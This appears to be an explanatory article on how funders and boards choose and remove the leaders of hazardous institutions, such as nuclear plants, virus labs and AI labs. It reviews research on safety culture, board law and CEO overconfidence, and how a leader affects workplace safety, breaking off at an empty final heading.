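# How funders and boards influence who leads research institutions, and what that does to safety culture

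## What is safety culture, and how can those who fund and govern an institution affect it?

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, speed or income. The term comes from the nuclear industry, but it applies to any institution whose work can hurt people, including virus laboratories, space agencies, university chemistry departments and frontier AI labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these institutions' money comes from funders, who may be donors, government agencies, investors or a parent company. The institutions usually also have a board of directors or trustees with the legal power to appoint, supervise and dismiss the chief executive. One claim is that funders and boards tend to replace cautious leaders with risk-takers, and that safety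 suffers as a result.

### Safety culture and safety climate

Nuclear experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), they formally defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes plant safety an overriding priority and gets each safety issue the attention it deserves. Other bodies use the term more loosely. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, the safety body for Britain's railways, finds no universal definition and lists several, including "The way we do things around here".

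The nuclear experts hold senior managers responsible for safety culture, which they say "flows down" from what those managers do. They list signs to look for: safety on the agenda of board meetings, enough money and staff for safety work, rewards that depend on more than output, and promotions that take a person's attitude to safety into account. One of their test questions is whether anybody can name a case in which that attitude decided a promotion.

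Chernobyl shows how those who fund and govern an institution can affect its safety culture. The Soviet state paid for the plant and set the targets. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, describes a political leadership that demanded faster reactor construction and an industry that learned to play down hazards. The safety test on the night of the accident ran many hours late because nearby factories needed the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas.

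Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how their workplace actually treats safety. In 1980, before the Chernobyl accident, the psychologist Dov Zohar published a 40-item questionnaire to measure it, tested on workers at 20 industrial organizations in Israel. Workers at the same company tended to agree with one another, and companies with better scores also had safety programs that inspectors judged more effective. Workers' views of management's attitude to safety were one of the two factors that counted most in the score.

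Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe safety climate as the surface of the culture at one point in time, which workers can report because they see it every day. The underlying assumptions are harder to observe, and many studies with "culture" in the title used climate surveys. Earlier reviewers had found more than fifty different themes in these surveys, so scores from different questionnaires may not be comparable.

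### What high-reliability organizations do

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that would be expected to have terrible accidents but mostly had not. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. Researchers call these high-reliability organizations.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes the five habits that this research identified. Staff look for new ways to fail, study near misses, and treat a long period without problems as a hint that they have stopped looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations and bring in people of different backgrounds to debate what an odd event means. A small group always monitors the actual state of operations. Teams practise responding to surprises. Expertise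 counts for more than rank, to the point that anyone can raise an alarm and stop the work.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that on aircraft carriers, the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has a duty to suspend flights immediately if something looks wrong. Superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not punish the sailor for a mistake, and they often praise a correct call in public. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to object does not prevent an accident by itself; the organization must also have agreed beforehand to treat the objection as decisive.

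The same study complicates any belief that a new leader means a new culture. A carrier replaces half its officers every year and nearly its whole crew every forty months or so, yet it goes on working safely. Rochlin and colleagues credit long-serving petty officers, experience that officers bring from other ships, and training that never stops. (The Navy around the ship stays the same, of course, which is more than one can say for a start-up with new investors.)

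This literature has weaknesses. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts, who helped found the field, concedes that most researchers still start by picking organizations they already think are reliable, which makes it hard to tell what causes the good record. Researchers do not agree on a definition, and the label has become a marketing term. The Berkeley group studied flight operations and control rooms, which are parts of much larger organizations, and how reliable work in those parts contributed to the larger organizations was beyond the project's scope. Their findings describe what a good safety culture looks like at the working level, but they include much less about how funders and boards might create or destroy one.

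### What a board can do, and whom it serves

Delaware's law matters most for American companies because so many of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the board in charge of the company's business and lets it decide how to choose officers if the bylaws don't. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary business decisions. Judges will not second-guess such a decision, even one that turns out badly, as long as most of the directors have no conflict of interest and the board acts with care and in good faith. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive for being reckless or for being too cautious, and a court will rarely review the merits of its choice.

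Boards differ in whom they serve. Directors of a conventional, shareholder-owned company may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so helps shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove directors, with or without a reason. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors serve the purpose written in its charter. Many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, and the state's attorney general is usually the outsider with the best standing to sue them.

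A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires them to include the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct in that balance. Enforcement is weak because only stockholders, not the people affected, can sue over how directors strike this balance, and those stockholders must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision is also protected unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The form therefore lets a board put safety ahead of profit but does not require it to. Stockholders still elect the directors unless the charter gives that right to someone else.

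Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on July 29, 2026. When a conventional board sells control of a company, it must seek the best value for stockholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must keep balancing all three interests even then, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). By that reasoning, such a board could turn down a higher bid from a buyer who planned to scrap the company's safety commitments.

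The facts of the case show how investors can gain control of a company by financing it. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had failed to raise new equity. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies to PBCs*, the terms of its debt required it to hold $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025. Two existing investors, who were also its lenders, provided the financing on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. One of them already had two designees on the board, but an independent committee negotiated the deal, so the deadline probably gave the lenders more leverage than the board seats did. Other stockholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims.

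Investors can also write influence into a contract. Vice Chancellor Laster, a Delaware judge, described in a 2024 opinion how investors had a company sign an agreement giving them extensive governance rights before they took it public. Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* says such an agreement can include the right to approve the board's decisions in advance, choose most of the directors, and decide who sits on each committee. In that case, the chief executive, Ken Moelis, held the rights, although the board was supposed to supervise him. A stockholder challenged the terms, and Delaware has since changed its statute.

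Many funders can influence an institution without a contract. A donor or agency with no vote can decline to renew its support, and directors who expect this may do what the funder wants before anyone asks. This kind of influence leaves almost no written record, so it is very hard to prove.

### Five channels of influence

Funders and boards can influence the conditions around a safety culture, but they cannot create one by order. Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn against treating culture as something that managers install. Funders and boards have roughly five ways to influence those conditions, which can be illustrated with an imaginary institute that studies dangerous viruses.

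Those who fund and govern an institution can affect its safety culture by choosing its leader. For example, an institute's board might choose between two finalists for director by picking the one who promises to open the new high-containment wing a year early. The board may simply want the wing open sooner, without intending any change in safety.

Funders and boards can remove an institution's leader. For example, if a director closes a laboratory for six months over a leaking seal, the largest donor might tell the board that its next gift depends on finding a new director. Even if the director stays, the threat may make them more reluctant to close a laboratory again. A board with the formal power to dismiss a leader can still fail to keep that leader out. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and he was back within days.

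A board can influence a sitting director through pay and targets. If the director's bonus depends on the number of papers and patents and isn't reduced after an accident, the director has a financial reason to put output ahead of safety. To guard against this, the IAEA's experts advised that incentives at nuclear plants should depend on safety as well as production.

Budget decisions can make an institution less safe even when no one mentions safety. For example, a government agency might pay for an institute's new experiments but refuse to pay for maintaining its air filters. Rochlin and colleagues observed a real case on an aircraft carrier after the Navy cut its preparation for deployment by "only" two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They managed it, but with visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

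The last channel is control of information, where the leader often has an advantage over the board. For example, the leader's office may soften the safety officer's report before the trustees read it. Delaware law protects board members who rely in good faith on information from officers, although the state's guide adds that they should read it critically. Kroll and colleagues describe how bad news can disappear lower in the organization. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. One defense is an independent safety unit that reports at a senior level, which the IAEA's experts recommend for large organizations.

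### The chain from funder to harm

The claim about cautious leaders combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: a funder sways the board, the board replaces the leader, the new leader worsens the safety climate, and the worse climate leads to harm.

Letters, minutes, contract terms or sworn testimony can show that a funder swayed a board. Timing alone is poor evidence, because funders and directors may both be reacting to the same bad quarter. Showing that boards favor risk-takers requires comparing the records of departing leaders with those of their replacements across many appointments, since a single notorious dismissal could be a fluke.

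To measure a leader's effect on safety climate, researchers need to give the same survey before and after the leader changes, preferably also at similar institutions that kept their leader. They also need to survey more than one level of the institution. *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that a company's overall climate affected how safely people behaved only through the climate in their own work group, which varied between groups in the same company. A reckless chief executive may therefore have little effect, at least for a while, on workers whose supervisor is careful.

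To test whether safety climate affects harm, researchers should measure the climate first and count the harm afterwards, because an accident changes how people answer the survey. Disasters are rare, so most researchers have to count injuries or near misses instead. Reported near misses are hard to interpret, because a rising count can be a sign of a good safety culture, in which people report more of their mistakes.

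If each of the four steps held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, the whole sequence would hold in about 24%. Funders can also affect safety without changing who leads. A budget cut may worsen safety under even a very careful leader, so a decline in safety after new investors arrive does not show that they picked the wrong person.

### Why labels must rest on acts

Here, a cautious leader is one with a record of delaying, limiting or stopping work because of possible harm, and a risk-taker is one with a record of going ahead despite documented warnings of harm. Reputation is a bad guide to which kind a leader is. The IAEA's experts predicted that everyone who read their account of a good safety culture would answer, "But this is what we do already". The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised looking for places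 where an organization's behavior differs from its stated values, because the real culture is found there. The same comparison can be made between a chief executive's speeches and actions.

People also tend to call a gamble bold if it succeeds and reckless if it fails. Anyone who labels leaders by outcomes will find that risk-takers cause accidents, because the accidents are the reason for the label. Leaders therefore have to be classified by what they knew and did at the time, whether or not harm followed. Some leaders will then fit neither description. A chief executive who held back one product over a safety concern and released the next one against written objections has a mixed record, so that person's dismissal is not evidence for or against the claim.

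## Do boards and investors tend to choose risk-takers?

Boards of large American companies promote overconfident executives somewhat more often than other candidates, and they also dismiss overconfident chief executives more often. Overconfidence here means a tendency to overrate a company's prospects or underrate its risks. An overconfident executive counts as a risk-taker only if they ignore documented warnings of harm. Separately, investors have a reason to want a bold leader even when nobody is making a mistake.

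### How a sensible board can end up with a bold leader

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, built a mathematical model of a company whose board wants only to maximize the company's value. Several managers compete to become the next chief executive. The board cannot observe their ability, so it judges them by the results of their projects. Overconfident managers underestimate the risks of their projects, so they take bigger gambles than they realize and have more big successes and more big failures than their colleagues. The manager with the best result is promoted, and coming last is no worse than coming second. Overconfident managers therefore win more often than equally able colleagues who judge the risks correctly.

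Promoting whoever has the best record can favor risk-takers even when they do worse on average. Suppose a company has five cautious managers, who each earn 10 for certain, and five bold ones, who each have an independent 30% chance of earning 30 and otherwise earn nothing. The bold managers earn 9 on average, so the company would do better under a cautious one. But if the board promotes the manager with the best record, it picks a bold one whenever at least one of the five succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the board picks a bold manager about 83% of the time.

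Watching the managers for longer helps little. Over ten years, each cautious manager earns 100, and a bold one needs at least four good years to beat that. Each bold manager has about a 35% chance of doing so, and there is about an 88% chance that at least one of the five will. To choose better, the board would have to ask how the managers got their results and what would have happened if their projects had failed.

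The example is more extreme than Goel and Thakor's model because its bold managers succeed purely by luck. In the model, managers differ in ability, and a good result is some evidence of it.

The model also predicts that boards will dismiss chief executives who prove to be very overconfident or very timid. Chief executives have much of their wealth and reputation at stake in one company, so they may turn down gambles that would be good for its owners. A little overconfidence offsets this reluctance and makes the company more valuable. But a very overconfident chief executive wastes money on bad projects and spends too little on finding out whether they are sound, while a very timid one passes up good projects.

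This correction comes after the promotion, and perhaps after some of the bad projects. That delay may be tolerable if the projects only lose money, but much less so at a virus laboratory, where the board might not recognize its director's poor judgment until after a leak.

### Why investors can prefer a harmful gamble

In Goel and Thakor's model, the board dismisses leaders who waste the owners' money, but it has no such reason to dismiss a leader whose gambles pay off for the owners and hurt other people. Limited liability makes such gambles more attractive because shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not have to pay its remaining debts or damages themselves.

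Suppose a firm must choose between two plans. Plan A yields 100 for certain. Plan B yields 300 half the time, and otherwise ruins the firm and costs outsiders 400. If the firm is ruined, its investors get nothing but don't pay the 400, so they can expect 100 from plan A and 150 from plan B. Investors and outsiders together can expect 100 from plan A and minus 50 from plan B. Even investors who understand the odds perfectly will want a chief executive who chooses plan B.

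Investors and the public would disagree even if the odds were quite different. Plan B is better for investors if its chance of success is above one third, but better for everyone together only if that chance is above about 71%. If the chance is between those figures, a leader who refuses to go ahead is protecting the public but, from the investors' point of view, doing the job badly.

Investors would prefer plan A if ruin cost them more than 100, even if that were only part of the whole cost. A law could make them lose that much by requiring the firm to post a bond that it would forfeit if it harmed others. An existing business worth more than 100 would have the same effect, because the investors would lose it too. The motive to take the risk is therefore strongest at a young firm that owns little besides its plan.

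Venture capitalists may care even less about the failure of any one firm, because they invest in many young firms at once. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Narcissistic Leaders Destroy from Within*, the researcher O'Reilly guesses that they "love" grandiose founders, since a fund that backs ten companies may need only one big success. O'Reilly admits to not having researched this, so the guess is plausible but is not evidence of whom venture capitalists choose.

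### Whom boards promote

In *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020), Banerjee, Dai and colleagues tested whether boards favor overconfident candidates. They inferred overconfidence from how executives handled their stock options, which give them the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. Executives already depend on the company for their pay and career, so prudent ones usually cash in their options once the share price is well above that fixed price. Those who hold on seem to expect the shares to keep rising. Inside knowledge could justify that expectation, but earlier research found that chief executives who hold on tend to lose money by doing so.

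The researchers identified 3,188 changes of chief executive at large listed American companies from 1994 to 2011. In about 1,900 of these, the company promoted an insider, typically from about four candidates, so an average candidate had about a 25% chance. A candidate whose confidence score was one standard deviation higher had a nearly 30% chance. Companies with more confident executives were also less likely to hire from outside. UNSW Business School's *Succession planning checklist* reports that the published analysis, which covers 10,595 executives from 1994 to 2016, also finds that boards favor overconfident ones.

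A rise of five percentage points is a modest advantage. It could add up if bosses also favored overconfident people at every earlier promotion, but the study covers only the last one. Some of the advantage may also come from the way the researchers measured confidence, because an executive who already expects to become chief executive has a good reason to hold on to stock options even without being overconfident.

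The advantage was larger when boards were "busy", meaning their directors sit on several other boards, or "entrenched", meaning shareholders find them hard to remove. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that such boards mistake luck for skill, as in the example of the ten managers. Their earlier draft, *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014), gives some reason to doubt this. It finds no significant loss of value at these companies afterwards, though there should have been one if their boards were choosing badly.

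Other boards may simply want a bold leader. In the draft, confident executives had a bigger advantage at companies that had bought many other companies, especially if those purchases had gone badly. Directors who had approved those deals may have wanted someone who would keep making them. The advantage was also bigger at companies with low risk and little research spending, where the board may have wanted a change.

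### Whom boards dismiss, and who comes next

The prediction that boards dismiss both extremes also has support. *CEO optimism and forced turnover* (Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues, 2011), which also used stock options to measure optimism, found that boards were more likely to force out chief executives with very high or very low optimism than moderately optimistic ones. According to Li and Tong's *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, the study covered 3,352 chief executives from 1992 to 2006 and found this pattern only at well-governed companies. Together with Banerjee and colleagues' results, this suggests that weak boards are more likely to promote an overconfident executive and less likely to remove one.

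Li and Tong compared departing chief executives with their successors, using 707 retirements and 356 dismissals at American companies from 1992 to 2010. About 41% of the dismissed chief executives were overconfident, compared with 26% of their replacements and 35% of all chief executives in the data. The proportion hardly changed when chief executives retired.

They also sorted the successors by what their predecessors had been like. The table shows the results for internal successors. "Timid" executives are those who repeatedly cashed in options after only a small gain, and "moderate" ones are neither timid nor overconfident.

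| Departing chief executive | Overconfident successor | Moderate successor | Timid successor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overconfident, retired | 60% | 36% | 3% |
| Overconfident, dismissed | 40% | 56% | 5% |
| Timid, retired | 3% | 61% | 35% |
| Timid, dismissed | 9% | 77% | 14% |

Very few timid chief executives had overconfident successors, even after a dismissal. Most of their successors were moderate. This suggests that boards don't usually replace cautious leaders with risk-takers, though the sample contains only about 60 timid chief executives. The measure of timidity, cashing in options early, also reflects caution about one's own money, and a person could do that and still ignore a safety warning.

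Boards that dismissed an overconfident chief executive were less likely to choose another when they hired from outside. Among the successors, 18% of outsiders were overconfident, compared with 40% of insiders. Li and Tong suggest that leaders surround themselves with like-minded subordinates, which leaves the board with few internal candidates who think differently. The company's investment also fell significantly after a board dismissed an overconfident leader, but not after one retired.

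These figures call for caution. Li and Tong may have counted some people who left for better jobs as dismissed, because they treated any departure as a dismissal if the chief executive was under 59, had not died and did not stay on the board. Their measure of confidence also depends on the share price. Companies often dismiss their leader after the shares have fallen, which makes the successor's options less valuable and may make the successor look less overconfident. An international study by Choi and colleagues, which Li and Tong cite, found that overconfident chief executives disproportionately had overconfident successors.

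Boards may also dismiss leaders for bad results rather than bad judgment. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates that 38% to 55% of CEO departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. In Li and Tong's data, overconfident leaders had worse share returns than moderate ones among those dismissed, but better returns among those who stayed until retirement. We would expect this pattern if boards kept lucky risk-takers and removed unlucky ones. This matters for safety because a leader can neglect a rare danger for years without affecting the company's results.

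Good boards may be able to avoid some of this. Campbell (2014), in *CEO optimism and the board's choice of successor*, found that boards tend to follow one moderately optimistic chief executive with another, particularly if the directors are independent or highly regarded. But Ding (2023) found that overconfident chief executives who leave a company are more likely than others to get the top job at a new one.

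### How chief executives influence their boards

Chief executives also influence the boards that choose them. Tuggle and colleagues (2024) studied board discussions at 88 listed American companies, which had 197 chief executives between 1994 and 2015. They asked companies for transcripts of board meetings, according to *Study shows how narcissistic CEOs influence boards of directors*, and used software to judge whether the directors discussed risk positively or negatively. They estimated how narcissistic each chief executive was from their pay compared with other executives', the prominence of their photograph in annual reports, and how often press releases named them.

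Boards with more narcissistic chief executives talked about risk more positively, and boards that did so approved more spending on risky ventures. *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the effect was stronger when the chief executive also chaired the board. According to the Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study, such a chief executive can decide who speaks, which outside experts to invite, and where to meet.

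The 88 companies came from a pool of more than 1,900, and those willing to share transcripts may be unusual. The study also does not prove that the chief executives caused the positive tone, since a board that already liked risk might have hired them for that reason. The measure of narcissism is indirect too, because the size of a photograph may depend more on the public relations department than on the chief executive. Researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Business instead used assessments by long-serving directors who knew the chief executive well. They found "unexpected associations" between narcissism and company outcomes, although most earlier research had been negative about narcissistic leaders.

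Chief executives may also influence who joins the board. Management Issues' *When CEO narcissism spreads to the board* describes research by David Zhu and a colleague in which narcissistic chief executives tried to choose directors with personalities like their own. If they succeed, the board will be less likely to dismiss them and may look for the same qualities in a successor.

### When boldness helps

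A board can have good reasons to choose a bold leader. In a draft paper, Banerjee and colleagues found that promoting an overconfident executive did not significantly change a company's value on average, but that large companies and low-risk companies gained. Companies that promoted such executives also obtained more patents without spending significantly more on research. Li and Tong found that innovative industries had more overconfident chief executives and that more of them lasted there until retirement, so boards in those industries may see overconfidence as useful.

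Much of this should apply to research institutions. Most ambitious experiments fail, but a director who funds only experiments that are likely to succeed will probably discover little. If failure means losing only a grant and two years of work, a board may reasonably want someone who is willing to try. But being willing to risk a failed experiment is different from being willing to risk hurting someone. A good director might fund a vaccine that is very unlikely to work, yet refuse to open the laboratory until engineers have fixed its air filters.

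It is less clear how often boards can find leaders who are bold about a project's prospects but not about its dangers. Someone who overrates the prospects may also underrate the dangers, and some studies link executives' overconfidence to workplace injuries. A board could check by asking what a candidate has delayed or stopped, as well as what they have achieved. The measures of company value in these studies cannot answer the question, because harm to outsiders lowers a company's value only if the company has to pay for it or loses business over it.

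### What changes when the funder is a donor

A donor gets none of the 300 if plan B succeeds. A donor who cares equally about everyone affected will compare plan A's 100 with plan B's minus 50 and choose plan A. This is the best argument for funding dangerous research with gifts instead of investments.

However, it works only if the donor counts the harm to outsiders. The donor, too, can usually lose no more than the gift and some reputation. If a donor regards anything less than a famous breakthrough as a failure, and only plan B can produce one, the donor will prefer plan B at almost any odds. Investors would give it up once its chance of success fell below a third. A donor who mainly fears embarrassment might instead press for the removal of a director whose work is risky but worthwhile. We can't predict which kind of leader a donor will favor without knowing what that donor wants.

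A board can also mistake luck for skill when its donors have no financial stake. If the ten managers in the example were laboratory heads, judged on important papers instead of profits, a board that promoted the one with the best record would still pick a bold one 83% of the time. The mistake might be harder to correct at a nonprofit, because there is no falling share price to alert the board when its leader's projects are failing. A nonprofit board that picks its own successors is also at least as entrenched as the company boards where Banerjee and colleagues found the strongest preference for overconfident candidates.

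That comparison is only an analogy, since all these studies of promotion and dismissal cover publicly traded companies. The usual measure of overconfidence, whether an executive holds on to stock options, doesn't work for university presidents or heads of government laboratories, who have none. Anyone studying whether donors and nonprofit boards favor risk-takers has to look at what the candidates did when someone warned them of danger.

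## How much does the person in charge change safety?

Chief executives affect how safely their staff work, mainly through the managers and supervisors below them, and the measured effects are moderate. Most of the evidence comes from staff surveys and injury records at workplaces such as factories, building sites and hospitals. It covers everyday injuries much better than rare disasters.

Few people doubt that leaders affect safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), an evidence briefing linked to a planned international standard, concludes that senior managers can improve safety by giving clear direction, getting visibly involved and overseeing safety systematically.

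### From the chief executive to the front line

*Safety in the C-Suite* (Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr, 2016) surveyed 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees at 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Senior managers rated the chief executive's commitment to safety, supervisors rated senior management's, and frontline employees rated their supervisors' commitment and reported their own injuries. The organizations had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and 43% were in the public sector.

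Where senior managers said the chief executive was committed to safety, supervisors tended to say the same of senior management. Frontline employees there reported more support from their supervisors, and employees with supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, conclude that a chief executive directly influences mainly an inner circle of senior managers. They reject the "romance of leadership", the belief that one charismatic person at the top directly determines an organization's successes and failures.

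An effect weakens as it passes from one level to the next. If each one-point improvement at one level produces half a point at the next, the chief executive's one point becomes an eighth of a point after three steps. The correlations in *Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016), which covers the wider project, fit this pattern. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none.) Across 102 organizations, the chief executive's commitment had a correlation of 0.48 with employees' view of senior management and 0.36 with their view of supervisors. Its correlation with minor injuries was −0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation with injuries that led to lost working time was stronger, at −0.33 in a group of 65 organizations, which would account for about 11% of the differences between them in such injuries.

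Thirty-one organizations took part two years in a row. Chief executives' commitment in the first year correlated at −0.35 with lost-time injuries in the second, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But this comparison did not adjust for injuries in the first year, so the same pattern would appear if organizations with more committed chief executives had been safer all along.

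Employees' opinion of senior management was very stable between the two surveys, with a correlation of 0.84. Senior managers' opinion of the chief executive was less stable, at 0.51, perhaps because some organizations had a new one. The difference could mean that a safety climate outlasts a change of leader, at least for a year. It could also mean that the average opinion of a hundred employees is steadier than that of five managers. Tucker leaves it to future research to find out how long a new leader takes to improve an organization's safety culture, which is the most important question for the claim about replacing cautious leaders.

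An organization's routines can partly make up for the lack of a good leader. In a separate analysis of the 54 organizations, senior management strongly supported safety even under chief executives who scored poorly on ethical leadership, as long as safety counted in senior managers' performance reviews. A board could require such reviews no matter whom it appoints.

These organizations were probably more safety-minded than most, since many of their leaders had signed a public safety charter. When the researchers mailed invitations to about 1,000 organizations outside the charter, only 1% responded.

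### Which kinds of leadership go with safer work

*The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) pooled 35 samples, totaling 15,749 people, from studies published between 2000 and 2021. It sorted safety leadership into three styles. Transformational leaders inspire people with a vision and personal attention. Transactional leaders monitor behavior and try to correct problems before an accident happens, while passive leaders wait until something has gone wrong. The paper examined how these styles relate to safety climate and "safety participation" (voluntary acts such as suggesting improvements or helping a colleague avoid a hazard), but not how they relate to injuries.

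| Leadership style | Correlation with safety climate | Correlation with safety participation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformational | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Transactional | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Passive | −0.24 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| All styles together | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The results of the pooled studies vary far more than chance would explain, so the averages hide large differences. The correlation between leadership and participation was 0.47 in high-risk industries such as mining and construction, but 0.08 in low-risk ones, among which Zhao and colleagues count the army. If that difference is real, the choice of a director matters more at a virus laboratory than at a library. The researchers also say in their summary that leadership has more influence in developed economies, but their figures are 0.22 for developed economies and 0.43 for developing ones.

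An inspiring leader may also make people less careful. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent effects of transformational leadership on safety compliance*, surveyed 309 workers at a large Chinese construction company twice, two months apart. Workers with more inspiring supervisors felt more obliged to them, and workers who felt more obliged followed the safety rules more closely. But workers with more inspiring supervisors also tolerated more risk, such as a building without full safety nets, and workers who tolerated more risk followed the rules less closely. The positive effect on rule-following was larger than the negative one (0.07 compared with 0.03 on the study's scale).

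The balance between benefit and harm depended on how much priority workers believed management gave safety. Among those who believed it was low, the benefit was 0.07 and the harm 0.05, so the two nearly canceled out. Among those who believed it was high, the benefit was 0.16 and the harm undetectable. A charismatic leader may therefore do little for safety at an institution with a poor safety climate, but might help at one with a better climate. However, the workers were rating their immediate supervisors, and few would know a chief executive well enough to feel personally obliged to one.

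### Do overconfident chief executives cause more injuries or fewer?

Boards promote overconfident executives somewhat more often than others, so it matters what those executives do to safety. Two studies reached opposite answers.

Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023, *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*) found higher injury rates under overconfident chief executives, and pointed to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture as the reasons. The difference was larger at companies where headquarters made more of the decisions, as one would expect if the chief executive was responsible for it. It was also larger where staff turnover was high, and smaller where unions were strong or corporate governance was effective.

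Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, found fewer accidents at companies led by overconfident chief executives. They attribute this to higher spending on equipment and research, which replaces worn-out machinery and produces safer methods even when safety isn't the goal. Consistent with this, they found the difference at companies short of cash, where a more prudent leader would have cut spending, but not at companies with plenty of it.

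The two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues studied injury rates, using records that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, collected from individual workplaces until 2011. Banerjee and colleagues counted "industrial accidents" across about 20,000 company-years between 1994 and 2015, most of which had none. They attribute the data to "the right to knowledge act", which probably refers to the federal law on disclosing hazardous chemicals. If so, many of their accidents may be chemical releases, and the count would leave out most of the strained backs and broken fingers common in ordinary injury records.

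The size of the effect Banerjee and colleagues found is hard to determine. They report about 2.4% fewer accidents under overconfident chief executives, and 4.4% fewer in accident-prone industries. For these figures, they added one to each company's accident count and took the logarithm, which makes differences look small when most counts are zero. Another of their models, designed for counts, implies about 55% fewer accidents. They also argue that spending on machinery makes work safer, but their main results do not support this, because companies that spent more on capital equipment had more accidents. Those companies may simply own more dangerous machinery.

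Both findings could still be right. An overconfident chief executive might buy a safer press and then make its operators work twelve-hour shifts. The factory would have fewer breakdowns and more injured workers.

The periods studied may also explain some of the conflict. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened the oversight of American companies, and overconfident chief executives invested less afterwards. Banerjee and colleagues found that these executives' apparent benefit to safety weakened at the average company after the Act, although it persisted in accident-prone industries. Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leading safely* that researchers who use OSHA's records generally study only 2002 to 2011, because OSHA changed its reporting rules in 2002. Chen and colleagues' result therefore most likely comes from a period when these leaders had less freedom to buy new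 equipment but could still overwork their staff.

In both studies, strong unions narrowed the safety gap between overconfident chief executives and others. This suggests that a leader's temperament matters less when someone else can insist on safe conditions.

On worker injuries, Chen and colleagues' result is the more convincing, partly because other researchers have also found that workload matters. In *Better safe than sorry*, Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024) found fewer injuries at S&P 500 companies whose chief executives concentrated on avoiding losses or harm than at those whose chief executives concentrated on gains. They argue that chief executives who concentrate on gains impose aggressive workloads. Zhang and colleagues found injury and illness rates about 13% lower under chief executives with broad careers, who also reduced workloads.

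But these researchers all used the same OSHA records. Others have studied how workplace safety varies with executives' pay and greed. Greedy chief executives apparently run safer workplaces, perhaps because they fear the cost of an accident. When researchers test enough traits against the same records, some will seem to matter just by chance.

### Chief executives who lived through disasters as children

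Another group of researchers, writing in Claims Journal in 2026, looked at more than 500 chief executives of large American companies between 2002 and 2011. They identified the county where each had lived between the ages of five and 15, and how much damage natural disasters had done there. Companies led by people from the worst-hit tenth reported about 24% fewer injuries per hour worked than comparable companies.

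The researchers suggest this is because living through a disaster can make a child more empathetic and more responsible toward others. As adults, these chief executives were more likely to invest in health and safety programs and to ease excessive workloads. Further tests did not support risk aversion as an explanation. If the researchers are right, a board might be able to find someone who takes business risks and is still careful with people's lives.

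The difference was largest where the chief executive had more power relative to the board. Chen and colleagues' finding about headquarters is consistent with this, although there the leaders did harm. The choice of leader seems to matter most, for better or worse, where others are least able to constrain them.

However, a tenth of 500 is only about 50 people, and empathy is the researchers' interpretation. People who grow up in hurricane-prone places may also differ from other chief executives in ways unrelated to the storms. *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* found that executives who had experienced fatal disasters early in life without extremely bad consequences ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had seen the worst were more conservative about matters such as debt and acquisitions. A board that favored candidates from flood-prone counties could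 therefore end up with either kind of leader.

### When the same people answer every question

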